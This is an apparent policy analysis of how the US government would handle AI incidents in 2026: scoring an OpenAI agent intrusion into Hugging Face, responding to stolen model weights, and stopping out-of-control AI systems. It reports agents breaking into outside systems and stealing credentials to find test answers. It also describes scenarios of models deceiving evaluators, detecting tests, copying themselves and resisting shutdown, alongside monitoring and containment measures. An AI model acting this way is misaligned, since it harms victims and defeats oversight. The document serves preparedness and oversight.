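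Trump removed the director, Sean Cairncross, in November 2026. Accounts differ on who filled in for him. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, reported that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, had become acting director. Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026) reported a few days later that Jay Clayton was filling in while Davies awaited Senate confirmation.

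If Townhall is right, Clayton oversees intelligence support, chairs the Super Intelligence Force and runs the office best placed to settle disputes between the three leads. That might make decisions faster, but he would sometimes be judging disputes that involved his own agency. The White House also plans to reorganize its cyber teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, but it has not published a completion date. It is unclear who would chair the Cyber Response Group today.

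### Whether the plan is still in force

The 2016 directive appears to still be in force. Presidential directives normally last until a president revokes or replaces them, and Trump doesn't seem to have done either publicly. CISA's web page *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)* still cited the directive in August 2025. A classified directive could have replaced it.

The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which explains how to carry out the directive, is out of date. Homeland Security published it in 2016, and in 2023 the Biden administration called for an update. CISA (2023) expected to publish the new version by the end of 2024. Instead, the agency released a draft on 16 December 2024, five weeks before Biden left office, and took comments until 14 February 2025.

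In August 2025 CISA still offered only the draft and the 2016 plan, and it doesn't appear to have published a final version since. Officials would therefore have to work from a ten-year-old plan or a draft the government has never adopted. The draft is clearer about some decisions, including who judges an incident's severity. Under CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update Public Comment Draft* (2024), the agencies in the Cyber Response Group would agree on a severity level, and the National Security Council would decide if they couldn't agree.

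### Scoring the Hugging Face attack

The severity scale runs from 0 to 5. In the table, "national interests" means the things listed in the definition of a significant incident. The last column is an estimate based on public facts, since the government doesn't appear to have published a score.

| Level | Meaning | Does the Hugging Face attack fit? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, baseline | Unconfirmed or trivial event | No; agents copied credentials and private code |
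| 1, low | Unlikely to affect national interests | Possibly, in hindsight |
| 2, medium | May affect national interests | Best fit |
| 3, high | Likely to have a demonstrable effect on them | Arguable |
| 4, severe | Likely to have a significant effect on them | No |
| 5, emergency | Imminent threat to lives, government stability or essential services on a wide scale | No |

When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, nobody there knew whose agents had carried it out or what they were after. Software developers around the world download models from the site, so an intruder who altered those files could have reached many other organizations, and that possibility is enough for level 2.

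The case for level 1 is that the attack hurt nobody and the agents were looking for answers to a test. But officials would have had to choose a level on 16 July, when they could not have known this.

A Level 3 rating is easier to justify if officials score several incidents together, which the directive allows when they are related. OpenAI's agents also probed US government websites and got into an Australian government portal, so together the incidents involved foreign relations as well as public confidence. However, OpenAI learned about the Australian case only in August, so in July officials would probably have scored the Hugging Face incident alone.

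A score of 2 is therefore reasonable, though an official could also defend a 3. Under CISA's draft, an incident becomes "significant" at level 3 and normally brings in all the coordinating bodies. At level 2, the government may use only some of them, and the FBI and CISA could keep working separately.

The scale also has a column for what the attacker intended, from causing a nuisance to stealing information to doing physical damage. The agents stole information, but only to pass a test. Officials would have to score what the agents did and how far it could spread, and give little weight to motive.

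Some duties apply at any level. The first federal agency to learn of a cyber incident must quickly notify the other relevant agencies, so if the FBI knew by 16 July, it should have told CISA. No public record shows whether it did. Threat response also includes linking related incidents, so it was arguably the FBI's job to ask AI companies whether the agents were theirs. But the directive assigns that work only in general terms, and an investigator who had never dealt with an AI agent might not have thought to call OpenAI.

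### Where the plan stops

The plan covers cyber incidents that have no human attacker, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers. Obama's directive defines a cyber incident as any event on a computer network that endangers computers, the information on them or the infrastructure they control, and it mentions malfunction and human error alongside malicious activity.

Threat response is mostly about identifying the people behind an attack and pressuring them. The FBI's 2026 cyber strategy treats its evidence as a basis for sanctions, diplomacy and arrests by partner countries, according to Mondaq's *Declassified*, a law firm's summary. None of these would stop an AI agent that was still running. The bureau can also send specialists within hours and ask a court for permission to disrupt computers remotely, which would be more useful, but it would need to know where the AI agent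 was.

Intelligence support would also be less useful. Spies can learn what a foreign military unit is planning, but if an American company's AI agent had escaped by accident, the best information would be in the company's own logs.

The plan also has no separate role for a company whose own system is causing the damage, though it has a role for victims and a way to invite companies that can help. In July, OpenAI was the source of the attack and, once agents had taken over part of its cloud systems, a victim as well. It had the records and engineers that everyone else needed.

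Treating an AI developer as an ordinary victim could do harm if its own agents caused the incident. Under the directive, federal responders generally let the affected company decide how to notify other affected companies and the public. This is fair to a bank that criminals have robbed. But if a developer's agents had broken into several businesses, the same practice would let the developer decide when those businesses found out.

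Treating the developer as a suspect has drawbacks too. The FBI has promised to "pursue the actor, not the victim", and a developer might reasonably be unsure which it would be considered. Its lawyers could tell engineers to stop talking to investigators just when CISA needed their help. The Hugging Face case suggests that this problem is manageable with a cooperative developer, since OpenAI came forward on its own, but a company that feared prosecution might behave differently.

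The third limit concerns harm that doesn't come from an intrusion. If a model helped somebody design a pathogen, the plan would not apply because no computer would be in danger. An agent that filed false forms on a public website, as Anthropic's did with the visa applications, would be borderline. The forms put false information into a government system, but the agent used the site in the ordinary way.

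Failures without an attacker are better covered, at least on paper. In November 2026, outages affected airlines, banks, Microsoft services and the NSA's communications. At a House hearing on 18 November, the Homeland Security Secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and the FBI's deputy director each said they had found no sign of a cyberattack, according to CBS News' *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say*. Clayton blamed separate problems with maintenance and technical changes.

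The three leads had checked whether an attacker was responsible, which is what the plan does best. After that, an outage gives investigators and intelligence officers little to do, and the owners of the systems make the repairs with whatever help they request from CISA. Representative Dan Goldman pressed Clayton on whether the cause at the NSA was external or internal. An AI agent that a company had installed to maintain its own systems would count as internal, so a search for outside attackers could find nothing while the agent kept making changes.

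### The case for three leads

Defenders of the plan can reply that Obama split the leadership on purpose. Catching an attacker, repairing a network and collecting intelligence take different skills and legal powers. No agency has all of them, so a single AI lead would still depend on the others. The FBI's strategy follows what Mondaq calls a "best athlete" model, in which the partner with the most suitable powers or skills leads each phase.

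The arrangement has also handled attacks that nobody had planned for. In December 2020 the government formed a coordination group after Russian spies hid malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds. In March 2021, when hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's email server software, it formed another and invited private companies to take part for the first time. A month later a court allowed the FBI to remove the hackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned computers. The government used the same kind of group in 2024 against Chinese spies inside American phone networks.

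These cases are good evidence that the plan is flexible. SolarWinds was a partial precedent for OpenAI's position, because SolarWinds' product had spread the attack and its staff were needed to fix it. But in each case the main suspects were foreign hackers, a threat the FBI and the intelligence agencies were well suited to handle. Agencies also told the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that sharing information in the first two cases had often been slow and difficult.

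Slow information sharing was tolerable with SolarWinds because the spies had been inside some networks for months before anyone noticed, and they were trying to stay quiet. An AI agent that broke into new systems every hour would give the three lead agencies much less time to agree.

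## Federal response to stolen model weights

If a foreign government or a criminal group stole the weights of a leading American model, the FBI would probably run the investigation. Other agencies could punish the thieves, restrict their access to chips or warn likely victims. But no published plan appears to make anyone responsible for working out what the thieves could do with the model and how to slow them down.

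### Why stolen weights are hard to deal with

Model weights are files that can be copied, so recovering one stolen copy doesn't prove that there are no others. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and about a week later somebody posted them online. Meta asked websites to take them down, but people had already downloaded the files and kept sharing them.

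A thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. The developer can't refuse dangerous requests to a stolen copy or ban its users, as it can when the model runs on its own computers, and the thief can retrain the model to stop refusing. The developer may not know about the theft, because its own copy is still there.

In the theft scenario that Wasil and colleagues wrote, the developer limits access to the weights, watches for disloyal staff and sometimes hires outsiders to test its security. Intelligence officers have seen signs that foreign states know about the model, but thieves steal the weights anyway. Even if the thieves kept control of the model, they could use it to attack other countries.

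The paper's only comment on what to do after a theft is that major international coordination with everyone who holds the weights might be necessary. That is probably correct, but the paper doesn't specify who in the US government would start it.

No theft of a leading American model's weights seems to have become public in 2025 or 2026, though a company could have kept one quiet or missed it. The publicly reported cases are less serious:

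- In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of taking confidential files about its Grok model before moving to OpenAI.
- In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. This was distillation, not a theft of weights.
- In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that unauthorized users had reached Anthropic's Mythos through a contractor's systems. They could use the model, but nothing public suggests that they copied it.

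### What the law protects

The law treats weights mainly as trade secrets, meaning valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A company with careless security could therefore have a weaker case against the thief.

Model weights are not normally classified because the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. That excludes a model that a company trained with its own money, though versions adapted for the military or the intelligence agencies might be an exception. Congress made nuclear weapon designs secret by law, no matter who develops them, but it has done nothing similar for AI. A developer can therefore decide who has access to its best model's weights, and those people don't need security clearances.

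Prosecutors would have three main criminal charges to choose from:

- Theft of trade secrets carries up to 10 years in prison per count.
- Economic espionage carries up to 15 years, but prosecutors must prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.
- The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers breaking into computers. It fits an outside hacker better than an employee, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that people don't violate its ban on exceeding their access merely by misusing files they were allowed to open.

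An export rule also covered model weights for almost two years. In January 2025 the Biden administration required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open one, which made sense because a thief would gain little from stealing their weights. It also set security conditions for storing controlled weights outside the United States.

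The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect a year later. Commerce rescinded it on 19 November 2026 and removed the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

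The loss of the rule probably makes theft no easier, because a spy would never have applied for a license. It matters after a theft because, under the rule, prosecutors could have charged an illegal export without proving that the weights were a trade secret or that a foreign government was involved. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security would also have had a clear reason to join the investigation. The bureau still has other powers, such as the export controls that Commerce used on a frontier model in June.

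### The first month

Suppose a developer in California finds signs that someone has copied the weights of its newest model to an unfamiliar server.

In the first hour, only the company can act. Its staff can close accounts, cut connections and save the logs without asking anyone, because the company owns the computers. They also decide whether to call the FBI, which no federal law written for AI appears to require. Until they do, nobody outside the company is looking for the files. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and that the company had not told the FBI. Executives believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but the FBI is better placed to judge that.

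If the company calls the FBI, agents could tell an American cloud provider that same day to preserve an account's records, then ask a judge for a warrant to search the account. If they suspect a foreign government, the Justice Department's National Security Division joins the case. Its lawyers handle espionage prosecutions and apply to a special court for permission to wiretap suspected foreign agents. The NSA could search the foreign communications it collects for mentions of the model. CISA could help the company secure its network, a role the 2016 cyber plan assigns to it.

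By that evening, someone would also need to tell the investigators what harm the thieves could do with the model. CAISI may have tested it, and the NSA may have measured its hacking ability, but no published directive requires either agency to advise the FBI after a theft. Without that advice, agents might treat the case like any other software theft.

The stolen weights could be on servers in several countries within a week. FBI agents posted at American embassies can ask the local police for help, and the State Department can press foreign governments. Dozens of countries, though not China or Russia, have joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, and each member keeps a contact point open around the clock for urgent requests, such as preserving data.

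The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force might ask to be notified of the case. National Law Review (2026) predicts that such notices will slow investigations, though the exception for urgent cases would probably apply. Officials would find it harder to decide whether to warn other AI developers and the operators of power grids and hospitals. CISA would want to warn them, but the FBI might want to wait to avoid alerting the thieves. The White House could settle the disagreement, but no public document sets a deadline for doing so.

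After a month, the Treasury might be preparing sanctions, Commerce might be adding companies to its export blacklist, and prosecutors might be drafting charges. These steps take time because the evidence has to stand up to challenge, and the thieves have been using the model for weeks by then. Somebody should be watching for signs of that use, such as a run of unusually skilled computer break-ins or a foreign product that behaves much like the stolen model. The Director of National Intelligence, who leads the collection of intelligence on foreign AI, comes closest to having that job.

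### The Ding case

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole confidential files about the company's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer for training models. Although he did not steal weights, his case is the best guide to how a prosecution for stealing them might go, because it went from the first theft to a prison sentence.

The dates come from The Wire China, NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* and the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

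| Event | Date | Months since the first upload |
|---|---|---|
| Ding starts uploading files to a personal account | 21 May 2022 | 0 |
| Google questions him about 66 files and closes the case | 8 December 2023 | 18 |
| An outsider tips off Google about his startup in China | Late December 2023 | 19 |
| Google refers the case to the FBI | 5 January 2024 | 19 |
| FBI agents search his house | 6 January 2024 | 19 |
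| Prosecutors bring the first charges | March 2024 | 21 |
| A jury convicts him on 14 counts | 29 January 2026 | 44 |
| The judge overturns the seven espionage convictions | 20 August 2026 | 51 |
| The judge sentences him to a day less than a year | 1 September 2026 | 51 |

The FBI moved very fast once Google called. Agents found that Ding had booked a flight to Beijing for 7 January, got a warrant within hours and took his passport the day before he would have left. Almost all of the early delay was at Google. Its systems record about six million uploads and downloads a day from company devices, and it learned about the startup only because someone outside the company saw or heard about Ding's presentation. Ding had already uploaded more than 14,000 pages by the first inquiry, when the investigator had him sign a statement that he had deleted any confidential files.

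Moving quickly also lost prosecutors some evidence. The agents who searched the house questioned Ding without reading him his rights, and a judge later kept the interview out of the trial. In a weight theft, agents would urgently want to know where the other copies were. Courts sometimes allow such questions without a warning when public safety is at risk, but prosecutors would have to argue that files on a server pose that kind of risk.

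The espionage charges failed because Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, while he was copying the files, that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Much of the evidence about state bodies, including his application to a government talent program, dated from late 2023, months after the copying described at trial had ended. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". A spy who was working for a foreign government from the start would be easier to convict of espionage, if investigators could prove the connection without exposing intelligence sources.

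The sentence was short partly because Google still had everything Ding took. His lawyers argued that the company had suffered no actual loss, which put the usual sentencing range at zero to six months (MLex, *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case*, 2026). Chhabria used that range but went above it because he thought it understated how serious the theft was. He also ordered Ding to pay Google nearly $190,000 (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). A company whose model weights were stolen would also still have its model, so a defendant could make the same argument, though prosecutors could point to the cost of training the model.

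Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the secrets to anyone, so seizing his devices and passport in the search may have done more than the trial to keep the secrets from spreading. The FBI could do this because he was at home in California with the files. If the thief had been a military hacker in another country, prosecutors could have brought the same charges, but the FBI would probably never have arrested anyone.

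### What the government could do about the copy

The government could try to seize the servers that hold the stolen weights. A judge can quickly authorize this for machines in the United States, and a company can ask a civil court to seize stolen trade secrets without warning the thief. Seizure would be the most valuable step in the first day or two, while the files might still be on a rented American server. If the server is abroad, the government would have to rely on local police or have Cyber Command break into the machine and delete the files. Breaking in could provoke the foreign government, and nobody could be sure that the deleted copy was the last one.

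Sanctions would do little to stop an intelligence service, but they could hurt a company trying to build a business on the stolen model, because the Treasury can freeze its assets and cut it off from American banks. A law signed in January 2023 also requires the president to sanction foreigners who commit or knowingly profit from significant thefts of American trade secrets that pose a significant threat to national security or the economy. Sanctions are therefore worth preparing, mainly to deter future buyers.

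The government could also limit the thief's computing power, because serving a large model to many users or training a successor takes many advanced chips. Under a rule Commerce issued in November, suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to any data center that gives companies based in China and some other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Commerce can also require a license by notifying a supplier that particular chips pose an unacceptable risk of ending up in such a data center, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Such a notice could be quick enough for the first week.

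The rule has weaknesses as a response to theft. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a few hundred chips might be enough for a hacking team. The Chinese government also has its own data centers. And the rule may not survive a lawsuit, since the Bureau of Industry and Security had pushed for a new law to give it this kind of power, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Restricting chips could still delay the thieves by months, which is useful because today's leading model could be unremarkable in a year or two.

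It is also unclear who would make the decision. Commerce's announcement (BIS 2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as evidence of a split within the government. In an emergency, a company that called BIS might reach people who could sign a restriction but not decide whether to impose one.

Warning defenders is probably the best option once the stolen weights have gone abroad, because it works even if nobody knows who the thief is. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer could use its own copy to find and fix the flaws that the thieves are likely to discover. The Treasury's new clearinghouse for software flaws and CISA's contacts with infrastructure operators would both help. The approach is much weaker against biological weapons, since a vaccine takes far longer to make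 than a software patch.

Diplomacy has a mixed record of preventing state-sponsored hacking. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and in September 2015 the two governments agreed not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer such intrusions for a while, but American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement. A government that stole a model is unlikely to give it back, but it might agree to guard it carefully, because it would not want terrorists or its own rivals to have a copy either.

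### Protecting weights before a theft

None of these options gets the weights back, so experts focus mostly on prevention. RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, sorted attackers into five grades, from amateurs to the most capable states, and described a matching level of security for each. It concluded that companies could not yet reach the highest level, and that doing so would probably take years and help from national security agencies. The study predates the models of 2025 and 2026, so it is a poor guide to any company's current security, but its five levels have become a common way to discuss the problem.

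Wasil and colleagues built on that study. They write that if intelligence officers saw a theft coming, the government could order the data center locked down, talk to the suspected attacker's government, or disrupt its hackers before they acted. For the most dangerous models, the paper suggests moving the research into a secure national laboratory and requiring security clearances for key staff. The weights would be safest there, but the government would have to take over part of a private industry, and the paper doesn't identify which agency would make that decision.

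NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum, is much more modest. The NSA's partnerships with willing companies, due within 120 days, may include technical support like that given to defense contractors. The agencies providing this support must coordinate with one another only "when practicable". The partnerships could still matter a great deal after a theft, because a company with existing NSA contacts would know whom to call in the first hour.

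The White House memorandum also defines "AI incident response" to cover detecting, analyzing and recovering from failures of AI systems and from "data loss or spillage", which could arguably include stolen weights. But the public text doesn't use the term again, so it gives no agency a task under that definition. The definition may have been written for the classified annex that the memorandum called for within 90 days.

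## Who could stop an AI system that is out of control

When an AI system runs on its developer's own servers, the developer can usually shut it down faster than anybody else. When it runs elsewhere, whoever controls those machines has to shut it down, and finding the machines may take longer than switching them off. The federal government can warn people, ask for help and sometimes get a court order, but no published law or plan appears to make one official responsible for stopping the system.

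### The October 2026 guidance

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices that define a control incident and cover how to prevent, stop and recover from one. CAISI developed them with the NSA and CISA, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. They build on NIST's ordinary guide to cyber incidents (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). They are mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

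National Law Review sets out what the agencies ask for at each of five stages:

- Prepare: Give agents only the access they need, build ways to cut them off quickly, and assume that they will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup. Senior leaders should accept the risk before a test starts.
- Detect: Watch the agent's reasoning, its software and the network, and make sure the agent can't interfere with the monitoring.
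- Respond: Shut down the agent automatically, pause similar agents, cancel the passwords it used and save the evidence.
- Recover: Rebuild from clean copies and test the controls before restarting.
- Report: Tell the people affected and the government.

According to National Law Review's description, the agencies do not name a federal lead in any of the practices. They receive reports, but none of them takes responsibility for checking that a company has stopped its agents or for coordinating a response that involves several companies.

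That limit is fair for a voluntary document about testing, but it leaves out most of the organizations that the agents have harmed. None of the victims of the 2026 incidents was training or testing an agent when it was hit, according to a TechRadar opinion piece. In May, CISA and the NSA published separate advice for organizations that adopt AI agents, with their counterparts in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It recommends limiting what agents can do on their own and monitoring them continuously (CISA, 2026). ASD's ACSC, the Australian agency involved, also advises considering simpler tools for repetitive tasks. A business that followed this advice would have fewer agents that could get out of control, but it would still need to know whom to call if someone else's agent broke into its systems.

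### Noticing the behavior

The developer is often best placed to notice first that a system is out of control. The October guidance suggests placing "canaries" in the test environment. These are decoys, such as a fake password, that alert staff if an agent touches them. The agencies also advise developers to treat an agent's output as a possible attack on the monitoring software.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, identifies detection as one weak point. It finds that detection depends mainly on tests before release and on monitoring by the developers themselves, with little independent checking. A model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, and nobody may be monitoring a modified copy of an open model.

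The RAND researchers list deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication (a system copying itself without help) among the warning signs others have seen in advanced models. But they found no consensus on which abilities could lead to loss of control or which signs are the best warnings. A duty officer who learned that a model had deceived its testers would therefore have no agreed way to judge how serious this was.

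Victims can also raise the alarm. Their own systems log what an agent did, and the agent's developer doesn't control those logs. However, companies often delete them after 90 days. Under a 90-day policy, OpenAI's 84-day delay in telling Australia about the Medicare portal would have left six days to save the evidence. According to TechRadar, Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, so the companies' logs could have been gone by then. Keeping logs for a year would be a cheap precaution.

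### Deciding what it is

A network might misbehave because of a software fault, a human attacker or an AI system acting outside its instructions. In *AI Incident Management*, slides for NIST's May workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories of AI incident. The first covers attacks on AI systems, such as model theft, and the second covers harm caused by an AI system's use or failure. Loss of control belongs mostly in the second.

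MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a two-part update to its ordinary incident guide. The part on attacks seems more certain. The part on misuse and malfunction is only a possibility, although officials have the least guidance there.

Trying to stop the system is a good first test of the cause. A faulty update normally stays off once technicians remove it, but an agent that is still running may make the same change again. A human attacker might do that too, so investigators would also need to find out which account made the change and whether an AI agent had been using it. They would need to check the agent's own explanation as well. The October guidance advises having people verify the key facts and using AI models from a different family to cross-check them.

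Staff shouldn't wait to learn whether the intruder is a criminal or a confused AI agent before acting. An expert at BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, argues in a sponsored BleepingComputer article that investigators should first ask whose credentials the intruder used, because its intent is usually unknown at that point. Canceling those credentials is sensible in either case. The cause matters more in the next few hours, when officials have to decide whether to look for an accomplice or warn everyone who uses the same model.

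### When to call the government

Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and companies' safety frameworks handled escalation differently. They recommend that developers write escalation procedures and practice them regularly. They also want governments to consider mandatory reporting and to give employees a protected way to raise concerns.

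The loss-of-control scenario by Wasil and colleagues shows why a threshold is hard to set. In it, an AI company has a new model that speeds up its research about tenfold, compared with two- to threefold for the previous generation. Tests suggest the model is close to being able to deceive the scientists overseeing it. It can also find weaknesses in the software that contains it, and the safety team fears it might soon copy itself to a distant data center.

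The model mostly behaves like a helpful assistant, but the evaluators don't think they could tell if it were planning something else, and it can recognize when they are testing it. The company uses it for research anyway, because it fears that a less careful competitor would get ahead. Progress accelerates until nobody can control it, and the system becomes able to resist shutdown.

Officials in the scenario have heard of this danger but consider it less urgent than China or the misuse of AI. The test results that would warn them are inside the company. Wasil and colleagues recommend that the government regularly interview developers' employees and place resident inspectors at the companies, as it does at nuclear power plants. Either measure could let the government learn of the results before the company lost control.

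They also recommend emergency plans with "triggers" that activate them. Test results alone would make a poor trigger in their scenario, since the model can detect when it is being tested. A duty officer could more easily confirm that an operator has tried and failed to stop the system, or that the system has entered someone else's computer. The second trigger would probably catch too many small cases unless it also required a minimum level of harm. But OpenAI's agents would have set it off when they broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, if OpenAI had noticed.

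Neither trigger would help early enough in the scenario, because the company could still switch the model off when its staff first become alarmed. Its leaders don't want to, so leaving the decision to the developer works much less well than it did in July, when OpenAI had every reason to stop its agents.

### Who can stop what

The table shows who could act once somebody has raised the alarm. The estimates of what each could do in an hour are based on how these organizations normally work and assume that someone with authority answers the phone.

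| Who | Possible action within an hour | Main limit | Can an official order it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Stop the agent, pause similar ones, suspend a customer or withdraw the model | Works only for models on servers it controls | No law written for AI appears to allow it; Commerce can restrict foreign access through export controls |
| Business using the agent | Switch off the agent and cancel its passwords | May not know about every copy | CISA can direct civilian federal agencies; private businesses normally decide for themselves |
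| Cloud provider | Suspend an account and turn off rented machines | Needs to know which account; often can't see what customers run | A judge can authorize a seizure if there is evidence of a crime |
| Data-center operator | Cut power or network connections to particular machines | May know who rents the space but not what is running | Same as for a cloud provider |
| Victim organization | Disconnect its systems, cancel stolen passwords and block known addresses | Protects only itself | Same as for a business using the agent |
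| Internet provider | Disconnect a customer or block known addresses | The system may be using other networks, and blocks can hit innocent users | A judge in some cases; perhaps the president in wartime |
| Federal government | Call the companies, send alerts and disconnect its own networks | Rarely controls the machines, and court orders take time | The president and agency heads can order their own staff |

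Older emergency laws might reach some of these companies, and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act is meant to create a power specifically for AI emergencies. In the first hour, though, officials would mostly be asking companies to act voluntarily. A respected official who knew whom to call could achieve a lot this way, since few cloud companies would want to keep hosting a system that was attacking hospitals. The companies would still want evidence, because suspending the wrong customer could shut down an innocent business.

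### When the model is on the developer's servers

An AI agent is ordinary software connected to a model. The software describes the situation to the model, carries out the model's reply, and repeats. If the model's developer cuts off access to the model, the agent can no longer choose its next step, even if the software is on a customer's computer in another country. The developer is therefore the most useful company to call whenever it hosts the model an agent depends on.

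Cutting off the model doesn't undo what the agent has already done. In one of the 2026 incidents, a security vendor and 14 other systems installed a malicious package from PyPI, a public library of software, according to TechRadar. If an agent published such a package, shutting down the agent would leave the package available to install. The library's administrators would have to remove it, and each victim would have to clean its own machines.

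Passwords pose a similar problem. Participants in NIST's workshop warned that isolating one computer may not contain an agent that has access to several tools and services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The October guidance tells developers to cancel only the credentials that they control. It leaves the rest to the organizations that issued them or the people who own the accounts, who may not know that anyone else has a copy.

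In a recent example from the BleepingComputer article, OpenCode, a company whose hosted service works with several AI providers, disclosed that a leak of access keys in October had affected 1.4 percent of its users. Some users reported unauthorized charges of as much as $1,700 in one night. OpenCode could tell its users about the leak, but the keys belonged to accounts at other companies, so the users had to cancel them there.

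The developer could also withdraw the model from every customer, which would be the surest way to stop agents whose accounts it couldn't identify. But a full withdrawal could cause a second emergency if hospitals and banks relied on the same model for unrelated work. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that responders who can't tell how far an incident has spread may suspend far more than they need to. Developers could reduce that risk by working out beforehand how to cut off one group of customers, or one kind of task, without stopping the rest.

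### When the model is somewhere else

If the weights are open or stolen, the developer can't shut down the copies other people are running. Someone must find the machines running the model and persuade or force their owners to act. The largest models need a group of expensive chips to run well, so the search can focus mostly on data centers. But according to The Future Society, no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them. Cloud companies could search their own customers' accounts faster than any agency could, if somebody gave them a reliable description of what to look for.

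Police have removed harmful software from large numbers of computers before. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took over the servers that controlled Emotet, a program that criminals used to break into companies. They used those servers to send infected computers an update that deleted the program that April. The operation succeeded, but British investigators had spent nearly two years mapping the network beforehand, and the criminals depended on central servers that police could seize. An AI system that had spread to unrelated data centers might have no central servers to seize, and a government would want to stop it within days.

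The government's legal options would depend on where each machine was, as they would after a theft. Gruetzemacher separates incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible". The distinction is useful in theory, but officials would seldom know during an emergency which kind they were facing.

112.ua's *Rand Corporation on the AI disaster response plan*, a summary of a Vox article, describes three last-resort options for governments in a RAND analysis: using one AI system to destroy another, shutting down the internet, and exploding a nuclear weapon high above the Earth so that its electromagnetic pulse damages electronics. Michael Vermeer, a senior researcher at RAND, said the world was unprepared for a malicious AI that had spread around the globe.

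The last two options would do enormous harm. Hospitals and emergency services need the internet and working electronics, and so would the people trying to confirm that the AI system was gone. No official could responsibly consider either option for anything like the incidents of 2026. The two options are useful for planning mainly because they show how much easier it is to act while a system is still in a few known places.

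### Checking that it has stopped and restoring service

Responders need to find other agents running on the same model, any software the first agent left behind and any passwords it could still use. In October, the agencies advised investigating similar agents and looking for hidden ways back into a system. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?*, a French news report on the guidance, says the severity of an incident should determine how much similar work a company pauses. In July, OpenAI found another version still running six days after reporting a complete shutdown, which suggests that companies should err on the side of pausing too much.

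Rebuilding a computer can destroy the evidence of what happened to it, so the agencies want developers to preserve the model's weights, the test environment and records of what the agent tried to do, including actions that the controls blocked. Victims also have to choose between recovering quickly and preserving evidence, but under more pressure. A hospital will want its records back the same day, so it would help if CISA or a private security company copied the affected machines before technicians wiped them.

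The October guidance recommends that developers replay the incident before restarting their agents, to see whether the new controls would have caught it. If the incident happened during training, the agencies also warn against repairing the model in a way that reinforces the bad behavior or makes it harder to detect. Developers would need their safety researchers for this, since a security team that is good at rebuilding servers may know little about training models.

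Restoring a hospital and restarting the AI agent are separate decisions, and different people should probably make them. The hospital can judge whether its records work, but it can't tell whether the developer has fixed the model. The guidance leaves the restart to the developer's senior leaders and recommends working with independent auditors to assess the controls. In a national emergency, somebody outside the company would also have to confirm that the danger had passed. CAISI's testers would be a natural choice to advise on that, but the October guidance doesn't appear to assign them that role.

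### Whether these are ordinary security failures

Some security specialists would say that most of this is familiar. In the BleepingComputer article, the BeyondTrust expert argues that a compromised or misled agent looks like any other hijacked account in the logs, except that it acts faster. He thinks the strongest parts of the October guidance concern credentials and access, which security teams have managed for decades. He also notes that the incidents are rare, with one AI lab disclosing six in 141,006 test runs, about one in 23,500.

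The causes of the 2026 incidents partly support him. Anthropic's test machines were on the open internet because of a misunderstanding with a partner, and OpenAI's staff didn't act on alerts they had. Better access controls and quicker investigation might have prevented most of the harm without a new category. If so, the FBI and CISA could treat a rogue agent as an ordinary intruder under the existing cyber plan, and the government could avoid a long argument about definitions.

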